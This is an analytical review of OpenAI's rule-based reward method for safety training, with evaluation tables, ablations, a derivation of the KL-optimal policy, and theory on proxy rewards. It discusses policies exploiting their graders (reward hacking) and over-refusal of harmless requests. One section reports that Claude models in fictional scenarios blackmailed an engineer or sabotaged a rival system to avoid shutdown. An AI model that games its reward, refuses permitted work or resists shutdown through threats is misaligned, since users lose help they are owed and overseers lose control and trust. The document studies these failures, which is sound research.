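The last two columns are counts calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with 330 replies in all and 268 harmless requests. Both totals are slightly below the stated numbers of prompts, perhaps because the evaluators left some prompts out.

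The rule-term model refused clearly fewer harmless requests than the human-data model, 8 compared with 41. Its F1 score was also 5.4 points higher, a difference more than three times the combined standard error. It scored only 1.3 points higher than the helpful-only model, with a combined standard error of about 1.1, so the F1 scores alone can't establish that the rule term helped.

However, F1 is a poor summary of this comparison because it is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, and the safety column counts replies to every prompt, most of which were harmless. If all the unsafe replies were answers to the 70 prompts that called for refusal, the helpful-only model gave forbidden content on 30% of them and the rule-term model on 13%. The drop from 21 unsafe replies to 9 is a little over two standard errors, while the rise from 5 over-refusals to 8 could easily be due to chance. The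 human evaluation is therefore evidence of a real but imprecisely measured gain in safety, with little increase in over-refusal.

### Larger tests on public prompts

For a larger safety test, Mu and colleagues sampled five replies to each of 790 flagged WildChat prompts and checked them with three automatic graders: the rule term's grader, the moderation model, and Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2. They also tested the models on 198 harmless XSTest prompts that fell within their content policy.

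| Large model | WildChat safe, own grader | WildChat safe, moderation model | WildChat safe, Llama Guard 2 | XSTest not refused, own grader | XSTest not refused, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 69.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Human safety data | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Rule term | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The safety gain over the helpful-only model is clear here, but its size depends on the grader. It is 27 points by the rule term's own grader and just under 10 by Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. Some of that difference may come from differing policies rather than grading errors, since Llama Guard wasn't built for OpenAI's rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* documents the same problem with other classifiers. WildGuard, an open safety classifier, matched the policy behind one benchmark well but was much too strict for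 another.

The human-data model did better than the rule-term model on every safety measure in the paper. The rule-term model gave about four times as many unsafe replies to the WildChat prompts, according to both the moderation model (4.1% against 1.0%) and Llama Guard (4.8% against 1.2%). OpenAI calls the two models' safety "comparable", which seems to understate the difference.

Still, many of the prompts that the moderation model flagged as unsafe didn't deserve a refusal. Human evaluators judged 283 prompts harmless, and at most 198 of those came from XSTest, so at least 85 were flagged WildChat prompts. If the larger WildChat sample has a similar mix, some of the human-data model's advantage came from refusing requests it should have answered.

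A rough calculation suggests that most of the human-data model's over-refusals were on flagged but harmless WildChat prompts. The model refused 9 of the 198 XSTest prompts (4.5%), which leaves about 32 of its 41 over-refusals in the human evaluation. There were between 70 and 85 of these WildChat prompts, so the model refused around 40% of them. The same calculation gives roughly 9% for the rule-term model. The exact rates are uncertain because the calculation assumes that people and the automatic graders judged the XSTest replies alike, but 40% is far above 4.5%. Testing the human-data model only on XSTest would have missed most of its over-refusals.

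The rule term didn't noticeably harm general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the rule-term model scored 74.4% and the helpful-only model scored 75.9%, each with a standard error of just under a percentage point. Scores were also close on GPQA (difficult science questions), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and Lambada (predicting a passage's last word). None of these tests measures whether the model's ordinary answers are well written.

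### Testing with the grader that supplied the reward

Mu and colleagues also had an internal test set of 588 prompts that called for compliance, 565 for hard refusal and 185 for soft refusal. The results look much like those of the human evaluation:

| Large model | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 87.0% | 97.8% | 92.1% |
| Human safety data | 99.0% | 84.4% | 91.1% |
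| Rule term | 94.0% | 95.0% | 94.4% |

The propositions used to score this test also supplied the training reward, so the test is not fully independent of training. The researchers respond that no test prompt appeared in training, that the test uses yes-or-no verdicts instead of the fitted weights, and that the grader was accurate on the gold set. They acknowledge that correlated errors may remain, and offer the human evaluation and the outside graders as further checks.

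Using new prompts rules out memorised answers, and leaving out the fitted weights removes any error in fitting them, but neither step helps if the grader is wrong. If the grader misses a certain kind of condescension, a refusal with that fault earns a high reward during training and then passes the test. Such errors would favour only the rule-term model, because the other two were not trained against this grader. The grader's accuracy on the gold set offers limited reassurance, because the researchers tuned the grading prompts and the cut-offs for "yes" on that set, and its synthetic responses may not resemble a trained policy's.

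The WildChat results are a better test of whether reusing the training grader for evaluation distorted the scores, because several graders scored the same replies. If the rule-term model had learned to exploit its grader, its score should fall more than the human-data model's when Llama Guard grades the replies instead. It fell by 0.8 points, while the human-data model's fell by 1.1. On XSTest, GPT-4 gave the rule-term model the same score as the training grader did. Reusing the grader therefore probably didn't distort the results much for disallowed content and over-refusal.

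There is no comparable check on tone, because the human evaluators recorded only whether a reply was a refusal and of which type. All the published figures on refusal style come from the training propositions. Blinding would also be harder in a test of style, because an experienced evaluator might recognise the rule-term model's wording. In the paper's sample replies, that model refuses requests for malware and for a bomb with exactly the same sentence.

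### How much of the change came from the rule term

The rule-term model differs from the helpful-only model in its reward, demonstrations and prompts, so the main comparison can't isolate the rule term's effect. Mu and colleagues separated the effects of these differences using medium-sized policies. The table below reverses the paper's printed headings for the two safety columns, for the reasons given in the section on fitting the weights.

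| Medium policy | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Ideal style in hard refusals | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only, before reinforcement learning | 71.1% | 97.3% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Helpful-only, after | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0% | 89.9% |
| Synthetic demonstrations, before reinforcement learning | 89.7% | 90.0% | 56.2% | 89.9% |
| Synthetic demonstrations, helpful-only reward | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0% | 92.3% |
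| Synthetic demonstrations, combined reward | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1% |
| Combined reward, no synthetic demonstrations | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% | 92.2% |

The cleanest test of the rule term compares the two runs that began with the synthetic demonstrations and differed only in the reward. Adding the rule term improved safety by about five points, nearly three standard errors. Over-refusal also rose by about two points, which could be chance. The F1 score rose by 1.8 points, about one and a half standard errors.

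The effect on style was far larger. After imitating the synthetic demonstrations, the policy produced an ideal hard refusal 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the helpful-only reward reduced this to zero, while the combined reward raised it to 77%. The policy kept the refusal style it had learned from demonstrations only when the reward also favoured it. This is the paper's strongest evidence for correcting the reward itself, but also the evidence that most needs checking by people or an outside grader.

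The combined reward can teach refusals without any demonstrations. A policy that gave no ideal refusals before this training gave them 62% of the time afterward. But it also refused 11% of harmless requests, compared with 6% for the policy that started from the demonstrations. A plausible explanation is that the demonstrations include good answers to harmless requests near the safety boundary, so a policy trained on them starts out better at distinguishing those requests from ones it should refuse.

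Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning would overstate the rule term's effect, so the right comparison is with a run that received the same training without that term. The helpful-only policy's safety rose by almost 14 points during reinforcement learning, even though its training contained no safety data. Mu and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness generally encourages politeness, which may go along with safer replies.

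### Correcting different base reward models

The rule term should help reward models that fail in different ways, because its fit adjusts to the base reward model's mistakes. Mu and colleagues added it to the overly cautious reward model trained on human safety data and to another trained on outdated safety data.

| Medium policy | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Ideal style in hard refusals | F1 |
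|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| Human safety data, with rule term | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% | 93.9% |
| Outdated safety data | 96.8% | 80.1% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Outdated safety data, with rule term | 97.9% | 90.8% | 75.2% | 94.2% |

(As noted earlier, the rows for outdated data follow the printed header. If those columns are swapped as well, most of the improvement was in safety. The F1 scores are the same either way.)

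Policies trained with the three base reward models alone had F1 scores between 85.7% and 89.9%. Adding the rule term raised all three to between 93.9% and 94.2%. This is good evidence that the method can correct opposite faults, though the experiments use one set of rules, one grader and probably one training run each.

Adding the rule term to the human-data reward model cut over-refusal from 25% to 8%, but unsafe replies rose from 0.7% to 3.8%, and the share of hard refusals in the ideal style dropped by ten percentage points. The policy trained with the human-data reward model alone had the best refusal style of any policy in these experiments, even when judged by the rule term's own propositions. Annotators who know the content policy well can evidently teach tone through comparisons. The trained policy's frequent refusals may also have helped, as they seem to have done for the policies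 trained with very small graders.

The case for the rule term therefore depends on the reward model it is added to. It supplied a missing refusal style when the reward model was helpful-only or outdated. With a reward model trained on current human data, its main effect was far fewer over-refusals, with a small loss of safety and some loss of style.

### The mix of prompts

Training the policy on a larger share of the available safety prompts during reinforcement learning made it safer and slightly increased over-refusal. The largest improvement was in refusal style.

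The balance between harmful and harmless prompts had a more predictable effect. Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of hard-refusal to compliance prompts and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Kim and colleagues found the same trade-off, and Kim and Kumar included harmless prompts to keep the policy from collapsing into refusals. A developer can therefore adjust how cautious the model is by changing the prompt mix, without changing the reward weights.

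A difference in labels slightly complicates the comparison with human data. The annotators labelled 2,679 safety prompts as requests to refuse and 2,679 as requests to answer. The rule-term runs used the moderation model's labels instead, which gave 2,537 and 2,855. The researchers left the imbalance in place to keep the prompts the same for every model. The rule-term model therefore had about 13% more compliance prompts than hard-refusal prompts, which pushed it slightly towards answering. This is unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten points in over-refusal, but it may have contributed.

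With the default mix of training prompts, the policy handled the style of soft refusals, the replies meant for self-harm requests, poorly. The mix had only about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as compliance prompts, according to the paper, though the ratio appears closer to a sixth from the published counts. Raising the number of soft-refusal prompts to roughly that of compliance prompts improved the style without worsening results on the other safety measures. The rules and the grader stayed the same, so the poor style was at least partly due to too few soft-refusal prompts.

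### How much human labelling the method saves

The human-data model needed labels for roughly 23,000 responses, four for each of 5,871 prompts, while the rule-term method needed labels for 518. Mu and colleagues tested whether comparisons could do as well with so few by cutting the human safety data to 518 responses, spread evenly over the content categories and response types. They kept the full set of prompts for reinforcement learning.

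The resulting medium-sized policy avoided disallowed content 94.9% of the time, about as often as the rule-term policy. But it refused 28.5% of harmless requests, compared with 6.3% for the rule-term policy, and only 1.2% of its hard refusals had the ideal style. The researchers call this result "slightly worse" on both safety and over-refusal. That fairly describes the gap to the full human-data model, but it understates how much more this policy over-refused than the rule-term policy. The researchers suspect that a reward model can't learn where refusals should stop from so few comparisons.

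Comparing the two methods at 518 labels each somewhat overstates the rule term's advantage. Different people labelled the two sets, as the paper acknowledges. The rule-based method also needed a verdict on many propositions for each gold response, as well as hand-written rules, tens of thousands of synthetic comparisons and a grader as large as GPT-4. The experiment shows that expert labels are more effective for tuning a grader than for training a reward model directly, but it doesn't measure the total saving in work or money.

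### Replications and newer benchmarks

No independent group appears to have published a direct replication. Even with OpenAI's released code and data, an outside team would have to supply its own policy, base reward model and training prompts. The closest work also changes the reward. Wang and colleagues borrowed the style of the rules but left out the learned helpfulness score. OpenAI's later method, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards both direct answers and useful alternatives. It compared favourably with refusal training, but that comparison doesn't show whether a rule term corrects a reward model.

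The Qwen team's hybrid reward, which caps the helpfulness score of unsafe replies and refusals, is the closest independent test of combining a general reward model with safety rules. With Qwen3-4B reasoning before it answered (the previous section covers the results without reasoning), training raised the share of safe replies from 59.0% to 97.4%, as judged by WildGuard, and refusals hardly changed, going from 6.5% to 6.2%. The win rate on general requests rose from 13.7% to 16.6%, but the GPQA score fell from 55.9% to 51.2%. GPQA is a small test, so the drop may be noise, but it is a reason to repeat the capability checks for each new model instead of relying on OpenAI's results.

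Over-refusal tests have quickly become less useful for comparing models. XSTest was already too easy for OpenAI's helpful-only model in 2024. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The older over-refusal collections were close to saturated, so they reveal little about how current models differ. Researchers still use them, and *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, measures over-refusal on XSTest's harmless prompts.

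*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) combines XSTest with OR-Bench Hard-1K and SORRY-Bench. OR-Bench Hard-1K tests harmless prompts that look toxic. SORRY-Bench has 450 plainly harmful prompts in 45 categories, along with 9,000 rewordings. A model that does well on text can still do badly on speech. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test for models that take audio, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Adding a written description of the background reduced the average refusal rate for every model tested.

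Harm and refusal need different graders because a harm classifier misses over-refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a refusal of a harmless request contains nothing unsafe, so the classifier correctly passes it. Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" catches many refusals but misses those with unusual wording. Trained refusal detectors also make mistakes. On one test set in the Qwen team's report, about one in six replies that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged as refusals were not refusals.

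The choice of training grader matters even more as training continues. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on rubrics for medical and science questions, then had three stronger models from different companies check the replies. At each checkpoint, they measured what share of the criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training grader were rejected by all three judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65%, while with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. The problem wasn't visible in the training reward, which kept rising to the end or close to it in every run.

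### A procedure for judging a run

1. Train a comparison policy on the same demonstrations and prompts with the base reward alone. Repeat both runs with different random seeds if the budget allows, since late checkpoints from one run can't replace a second run.

2. Have people label the response type of each test prompt. Include harmless requests that the moderation model flags, because public collections may miss over-refusal near the developer's own safety boundary. With 300 harmless prompts per model, a rise in refusals from 5% to 8% is only about 1.5 standard errors; with 1,000 it is about 2.7.

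3. Report unsafe replies as a share of the requests that should be refused, and refusals as a share of the requests that should be answered. Give hard-refusal and soft-refusal style separately. Use F1 only alongside these figures.

4. Grade the replies with at least two models that had no part in training, preferably from different developers, and use one suited to detecting refusals as well as one for harm. Where they disagree, check the replies against the written policy before deciding which grader is wrong.

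5. Ask people to rate tone without knowing which model wrote each reply. Include random refusals and some that the training grader scored as ideal, so that faults it can't detect have a chance to appear.

6. Repeat the outside grading at several checkpoints. Suppose the training grader newly marks 200 refusals as free of judgmental language between two checkpoints, and the outside judges all reject 80 of them. The rate of false improvement is 40%. If it keeps rising, stop or return to an earlier checkpoint.

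7. Compare answers to ordinary requests side by side, and rerun the capability tests. A policy can pass every refusal test and still give worse answers than it did before.

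## What the correction leaves to the base reward model

A short proof using Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows which choices the rule term leaves to the base reward model.

### Splitting the best policy in two

Fix one prompt and write π(y) for the probability that the policy assigns to response y. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) R_tot(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

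where both sums run over all possible responses and the second is the KL divergence. Now define a candidate policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( R_tot(y) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R_tot(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Putting this into J(π) makes π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the unique best policy. Because R_tot is a sum, its exponential is a product:

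π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( R_rm(y) / β ) · exp( w·φ(y) / β )

Here w·φ is the rule term, Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ. The first two factors together give the best policy under the base reward alone, so the rule term contributes only the third factor.

In the worked example with three responses, the rule term is +1.5 for the ideal refusal and −1.5 for the disallowed content. The difference of 3.0 multiplies the odds of the ideal refusal against the disallowed content by e³, or about 20, when β is 1. When β is 0.5, it multiplies them by e⁶, or about 400. The base reward pulls the other way, so the final odds are lower, at about 7 to 1 and 55 to 1. If the starting model wrote all three responses equally often, the best policies would be:

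| Response | Base reward, β = 1 | Combined reward, β = 1 | Base reward, β = 0.5 | Combined reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | 19.2% | 66.5% | 9.4% | 86.7% |
| Judgmental refusal | 28.6% | 24.5% | 21.0% | 11.7% |
| Disallowed content | 52.2% | 9.0% | 69.6% | 1.6% |

Lowering β makes the policy follow its reward more closely, even if that reward is bad. It can't change the relative weight of the base reward and the rule term, because β divides both.

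For a group of responses with the same features, the rule term changes how often the policy produces a response from the group, but not the relative frequencies of the responses within it.

The average quality of the policy's answers can still change, because some groups grow and others shrink. Mu and colleagues' rules for harmless requests discourage references to a policy, law or ethical code. Suppose half of a policy's answers to a question about self-defence cite the law, and 90% of those are correct, compared with 70% of the rest. With a weight of −1 on citing the law and β at 1, the share of answers that cite it falls from 50% to 27%, and overall accuracy falls from 80% to about 75%. Overall accuracy falls because the policy writes fewer of the more accurate answers, although each group is as accurate as before.

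### Where the formula stops being exact

The features are probabilities, so two responses rarely have exactly equal scores. If the grader gives one answer 0.92 on "fully complies" and an equally complete answer 0.80, a weight of 1.5 gives the first a reward advantage of 0.18. That multiplies its odds by 1.2 when β is 1, and by 6 when β is 0.1. With a weak KL penalty, small grading errors can therefore affect choices that the rules were not meant to influence.

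Training also stops before it reaches the optimum. Mu and colleagues' main experiments used each safety prompt only once during reinforcement learning. Kim and Kumar used a KL coefficient of 0.001, at which nearly all the probability would go to the highest-scoring response under the formula. With a coefficient that small, the learning rate and the number of training steps probably limit the policy's movement more than the KL penalty does.

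Unfinished training can change the relative odds of two responses even when their rewards are equal. A policy learns only from the responses it samples, and it samples common ones more often. If two refusals both score above average, the more common one usually gets more reinforcement, which widens the gap between their probabilities. The exact result is useful for predicting which qualities the rule term directly encourages or discourages, but not the precise mix of replies.

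### Accuracy, flattery and length

None of Mu and colleagues' 21 propositions covers whether a response flatters the user or shifts towards the user's opinion. Suppose the base reward model scores a flattering answer to the baseball question 0.6 higher than a plain one, and the grader gives both the same features. When β is 1, the base reward multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by 1.8, with or without the rule term. The correction can therefore stop the policy from refusing the question without discouraging it from praising the user for asking.

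The rules for hard refusals penalise anything beyond a brief refusal, but the rules for harmless requests don't mention length. If the base reward model gives higher scores to longer answers, the policy will still learn to write long answers to those requests.

Accuracy is a partial exception, because the "fully complies" proposition covers whether an answer is complete and accurate. But the large grader made the most mistakes on this proposition, and a language model can't reliably catch a false claim that it would also make. The base reward model has a similar weakness when its annotators preferred a confident answer without checking it. Adding the two scores doesn't correct an error that both reward.

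A developer can add a rule for another quality by writing a proposition for it, as Gaebler and colleagues did for sycophancy. Mu and colleagues recommend doing this only where a rule is easy to state and judge. For essay writing, they suggest that developers could use a rule to forbid slang and human comparisons to assess overall coherence. That division seems sensible, but it means that replacing the base reward model can change how every quality without a rule is scored. Refitting the weights restores the intended order of refusals but doesn't preserve how the old model scored explanations.

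### Removing the base score from safety prompts

Mu and colleagues' run without the base score on safety prompts tests part of this account. Under the formula, responses to those prompts with equal features should keep the relative odds they had under the starting model. The traits covered by the rules should therefore change much as they do with the base score, but other aspects of the answers should stop improving.

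The policy avoided disallowed content in 94.1% of its replies, compared with 94.5% when it trained on both scores. (These figures assume, as before, that the appendix table has its two safety headings reversed.) Its F1 score was 92.7%, compared with 94.1%. These two differences, and those in over-refusal and refusal style described earlier, are all small, at most one and a half standard errors.

Mu and colleagues say that removing the base score slightly increased over-refusal. If the effect is real, it could come from how they fitted the weights. Suppose the helpful-only reward model already scores a good answer 0.8 above a refusal. The rule term then has to add only 0.2 to reach the lead of 1 that the fit aims for, and without the base score, the lead is only 0.2. The paper doesn't mention refitting the weights for this experiment, so some corrections may have been too weak to work alone.

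None of the four measures covers the quality of the answers, which is where the formula predicts the largest loss.

### When a reward omits something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a theory of what happens to qualities that a reward leaves out. It describes a world by L attributes, such as the revenue and the community well-being that a website produces. A person wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually requires reducing another. The person gives a robot a proxy, a substitute goal that includes only some of the attributes.

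Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase its score, so the state could not have been final.

One example is a content recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality of engagement.

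Suppose the first two attributes start at 1 each and the last two, diversity and well-being, start at 7 each. No attribute can fall below zero, and the robot shifts resources evenly. Utility rises from 16 to 20 when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to about 14, so someone watching only the proxy would miss the fall in utility. The starting values and the path are invented, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation also shows early gains followed by losses.

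The loss need not always be large. They prove that it can grow without limit, whichever attributes the proxy includes, under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

A reward made only of Mu and colleagues' rules would omit most of what makes an answer useful. Adding the base reward restores many of those qualities but also introduces the base reward model's errors. The restored qualities are a strong reason to keep a general reward even when, as in the experiment above, the safety results are almost the same without it. Qualities that neither score measures are still left out.

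The KL penalty is another difference between chat training and the theoretical model. According to the formula, responses with the same combined reward keep the relative odds they had under the starting model, so an unmeasured quality doesn't automatically fall to its minimum. It declines if the highest-reward responses tend to be worse in that respect, as in the example of answers that cite the law. A weaker penalty concentrates the policy more on the highest-reward responses and brings it closer to the situation in the theorem.

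Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes fixed while the robot improves the others, which rules out the harmful trade. The KL penalty is a rough version of this, since it discourages all change, including change for the better. The second is to keep revising the proxy. At each point, the person selects the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in utility per unit of resources. In the recommendation example, revenue starts at 1 and diversity at 7, so a unit of resources initially adds seven times as much utility through revenue as through diversity. This advantage disappears when both reach 5, and the person should then change the proxy or stop.

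The guarantee for this second remedy holds only for small steps and if the robot doesn't waste resources, but it still supports revisiting the rules after each training run. A rule against judgmental language may help a lot while a third of refusals are preachy, and very little once almost none are. By then the policy may have developed some other fault that no rule covers.

A reward can also go wrong by including something people value only as a step towards something else. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward for reaching a final goal but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy reward also includes a small reward for an intermediate goal, the agent earns more on average by staying at that intermediate goal forever. Encouraging a distressed user to seek professional help is also a means to an end.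 In training on single replies, the policy has little opportunity to repeat this advice. The risk would be greater with rewards that accumulate over a long conversation, where repeating the advice could earn more reward than helping the user act on it.

### From one prompt to another

The formula treats each prompt as a separate problem, so it predicts that the rule term changes nothing on prompts where it doesn't apply. A real policy uses the same network for every prompt, so training on some requests can improve or worsen its responses to others.

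For example, the helpful-only policy became safer during reinforcement learning. If Mu and colleagues are right that politeness was the cause, which they didn't test, that would also explain why the policy still wrote no hard refusals in the ideal style, since a polite reply can be far too long.

The same reward left safety almost unchanged in a policy that had first learned from the synthetic demonstrations. Perhaps helpfulness training moves policies towards a moderate level of safety wherever they start. But the second run also included safety prompts, so the two runs aren't strictly comparable. Either way, a policy trained on the combined reward probably gets some of its safety from the base reward model, and a new base reward model might not provide it.

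The paper offers much less evidence on whether the rule term's own effects extend to other topics. Its test prompts are new, but they cover the same four content areas as the training prompts. For the over-refusal test, Mu and colleagues removed 52 XSTest prompts because those prompts fell outside the content policy. They could have shown whether learning to answer harmless questions about crime or self-harm also reduced refusals on other topics.

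One published example is mildly encouraging. After a long role-play designed to get around the model's safeguards, a user asked for malicious code. The helpful-only model stayed in character and provided it, while the rule-term model gave its usual brief refusal. A single example can't show how often that happens.

### Evidence that trained behaviour can be narrow

In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes sabotaged a competing system or blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. To correct this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) generated thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refrained from misconduct. This reduced misconduct on the test scenarios only from 22% to 15%.

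Responses that also explained the assistant's ethical reasons lowered the rate much further, to about 3%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misconduct in broader automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on the dilemmas.

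The most efficient dataset was quite different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice was essential. Without a final step that rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate of misconduct was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full dataset.

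These experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning and concerned much graver behaviour than a preachy refusal, so they aren't a direct test of rule terms, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Mu and colleagues' rules for hard refusals penalise explanation, so the replies that earn the highest reward leave out the kind of reasoning that helped Claude. A policy could learn the reasons elsewhere, such as from separate documents or advice, and still refuse briefly.

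The base reward model may not score responses well when the rules don't cover a request. When Kutasov and colleagues selected training transcripts with their general preference model instead of a language-model judge, the results were even worse. They think the preference model was poor at identifying the right behaviour in those scenarios. Requests outside the rules can also be outside the base model's training data, and then neither part of the combined reward is a good guide.

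Varying the form of the training prompts can help. Nearly all of the harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models used ordinary chats, and it carried over poorly to situations where the models used tools. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts made Claude improve faster on the test dilemmas, even though the user requests stayed the same and the tools were useless for them. A developer using a rule term could vary its safety prompts this way without rewriting any rules.

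What a model learned earlier also affects how it generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of their intended behaviour before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. The same rules and weights might therefore generalise differently in two policies, even if both policies refused the training prompts in similar ways.

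Developers still can't reliably predict these effects. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki calling generalisation "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives one reason for redirecting the work of Anthropic's interpretability team as the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

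### Is a narrow correction a fault?

A defender of rule terms can reply that the correction is meant to be narrow and predictable. A developer who wants shorter apologies doesn't want to change how the model explains chemistry. Kutasov and colleagues partly agree, since they consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. They object to training on a test that represents a much broader failure, because the score improves while the underlying problem remains and becomes harder to detect.

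Targeted training can also generalise further than their results suggest. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which probably discouraged fixes that suited only one test. The two sets of results may be compatible, because a fix can work on new tests of the same fault without correcting other faults.

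For tone, the defence is convincing. Preferring one brief apology to three sentences of explanation is largely a convention. A model can't work it out from general principles, and little harm results if the model fails to generalise it. The defence is less convincing for the decision to refuse, because a content policy can't list every dangerous request. The trained model has to recognise unlisted dangers without also refusing harmless requests that resemble them. A developer can check this by leaving a whole content area, such as hate speech, out of the rules and the safety prompts, then testing the trained model on both harmful and harmless requests from that area.

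## How the two terms interact as training goes on

Fitting the weights makes the combined reward rank a fixed set of sample responses correctly. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses, and the algorithm reinforces those that score highest, even if the high score is a mistake. In the worked example, the ideal refusal totals 2.5, the judgmental refusal 1.5 and the disallowed content 0.5. That order can fail in training even if the weights never change, because the policy may produce disallowed responses that the base reward model scores far above the samples, or responses that the grader scores incorrectly. The policy may also satisfy every rule while getting worse in ways that no rule covers.

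### A penalty of fixed size

Each feature is a probability, so the penalty for disallowed content in the example can't exceed 1.5, however harmful the reply. The base score has no such limit, so a forbidden reply with a base score above 4.0 scores higher overall than the ideal refusal.

Whether the policy finds such replies depends partly on how much their base scores vary. Suppose the forbidden replies that the starting model writes have normally distributed base scores, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1. About one in 44 already scores above 4.0. If a group of responses has normally distributed total rewards with mean m and standard deviation s, the formula for the best policy gives the group a probability proportional to

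(starting share) · exp( (m + s²/(2β)) / β )

The group therefore competes as if every response in it scored m + s²/(2β). Ideal refusals hardly vary, because the rules allow little beyond a brief apology and a statement of inability, so their effective score stays close to 2.5. For the forbidden replies, m is 0.5 and s is 1:

| KL coefficient β | Effective score, forbidden replies | Effective score, ideal refusals |
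|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

β still divides both terms of the reward equally. But a smaller β makes a group's best responses count for more, and the fit checked only typical ones. Real scores don't have an endless upper tail and training stops before the optimum, so the last row exaggerates the danger. Still, a long answer has much more room to vary than a two-sentence refusal, and hard optimisation favours whatever has room to vary.

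*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that a learned reward model can be accurate on average but still overrate certain responses, and that training concentrates the policy on those responses, some of which never appeared in the preference data. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between measured and true reward grows predictably with the strength of optimisation. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less than the one before.

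In a familiar pattern, true quality rises, peaks and falls while the measured reward keeps climbing, but this isn't inevitable. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), it depends on how the errors in the reward relate to the behaviour that training favours. An error shared by every response to a prompt has no effect, as explained earlier.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which the policy exploited until training collapsed. A rule term might not have been enough to prevent this. Suppose that, on a harmless request, the base reward model adds 0.4 for every apology, and the feature "contains a short apology", which can't go above 1, has a weight of −1. One apology changes the total by −0.6, so the rule term corrects the error in responses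 with a single apology. Three apologies gain 1.2 from the base reward model and lose at most 1, so a policy that happens to repeat itself would get a higher total than one that doesn't apologize.

DeepSeek's developers dealt with this risk by using preference rewards only briefly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a final training stage in which the reward on general prompts was the sum of a learned reward model's score, a format score and a bonus for keeping to one language. The stage lasted 1,700 steps, but the developers used preference rewards only in the last 400 because they found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. Mu and colleagues mostly used each safety prompt only once, so their results give little evidence of how their fitted weights would hold up in a longer run.

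### After the policy has learned the rules

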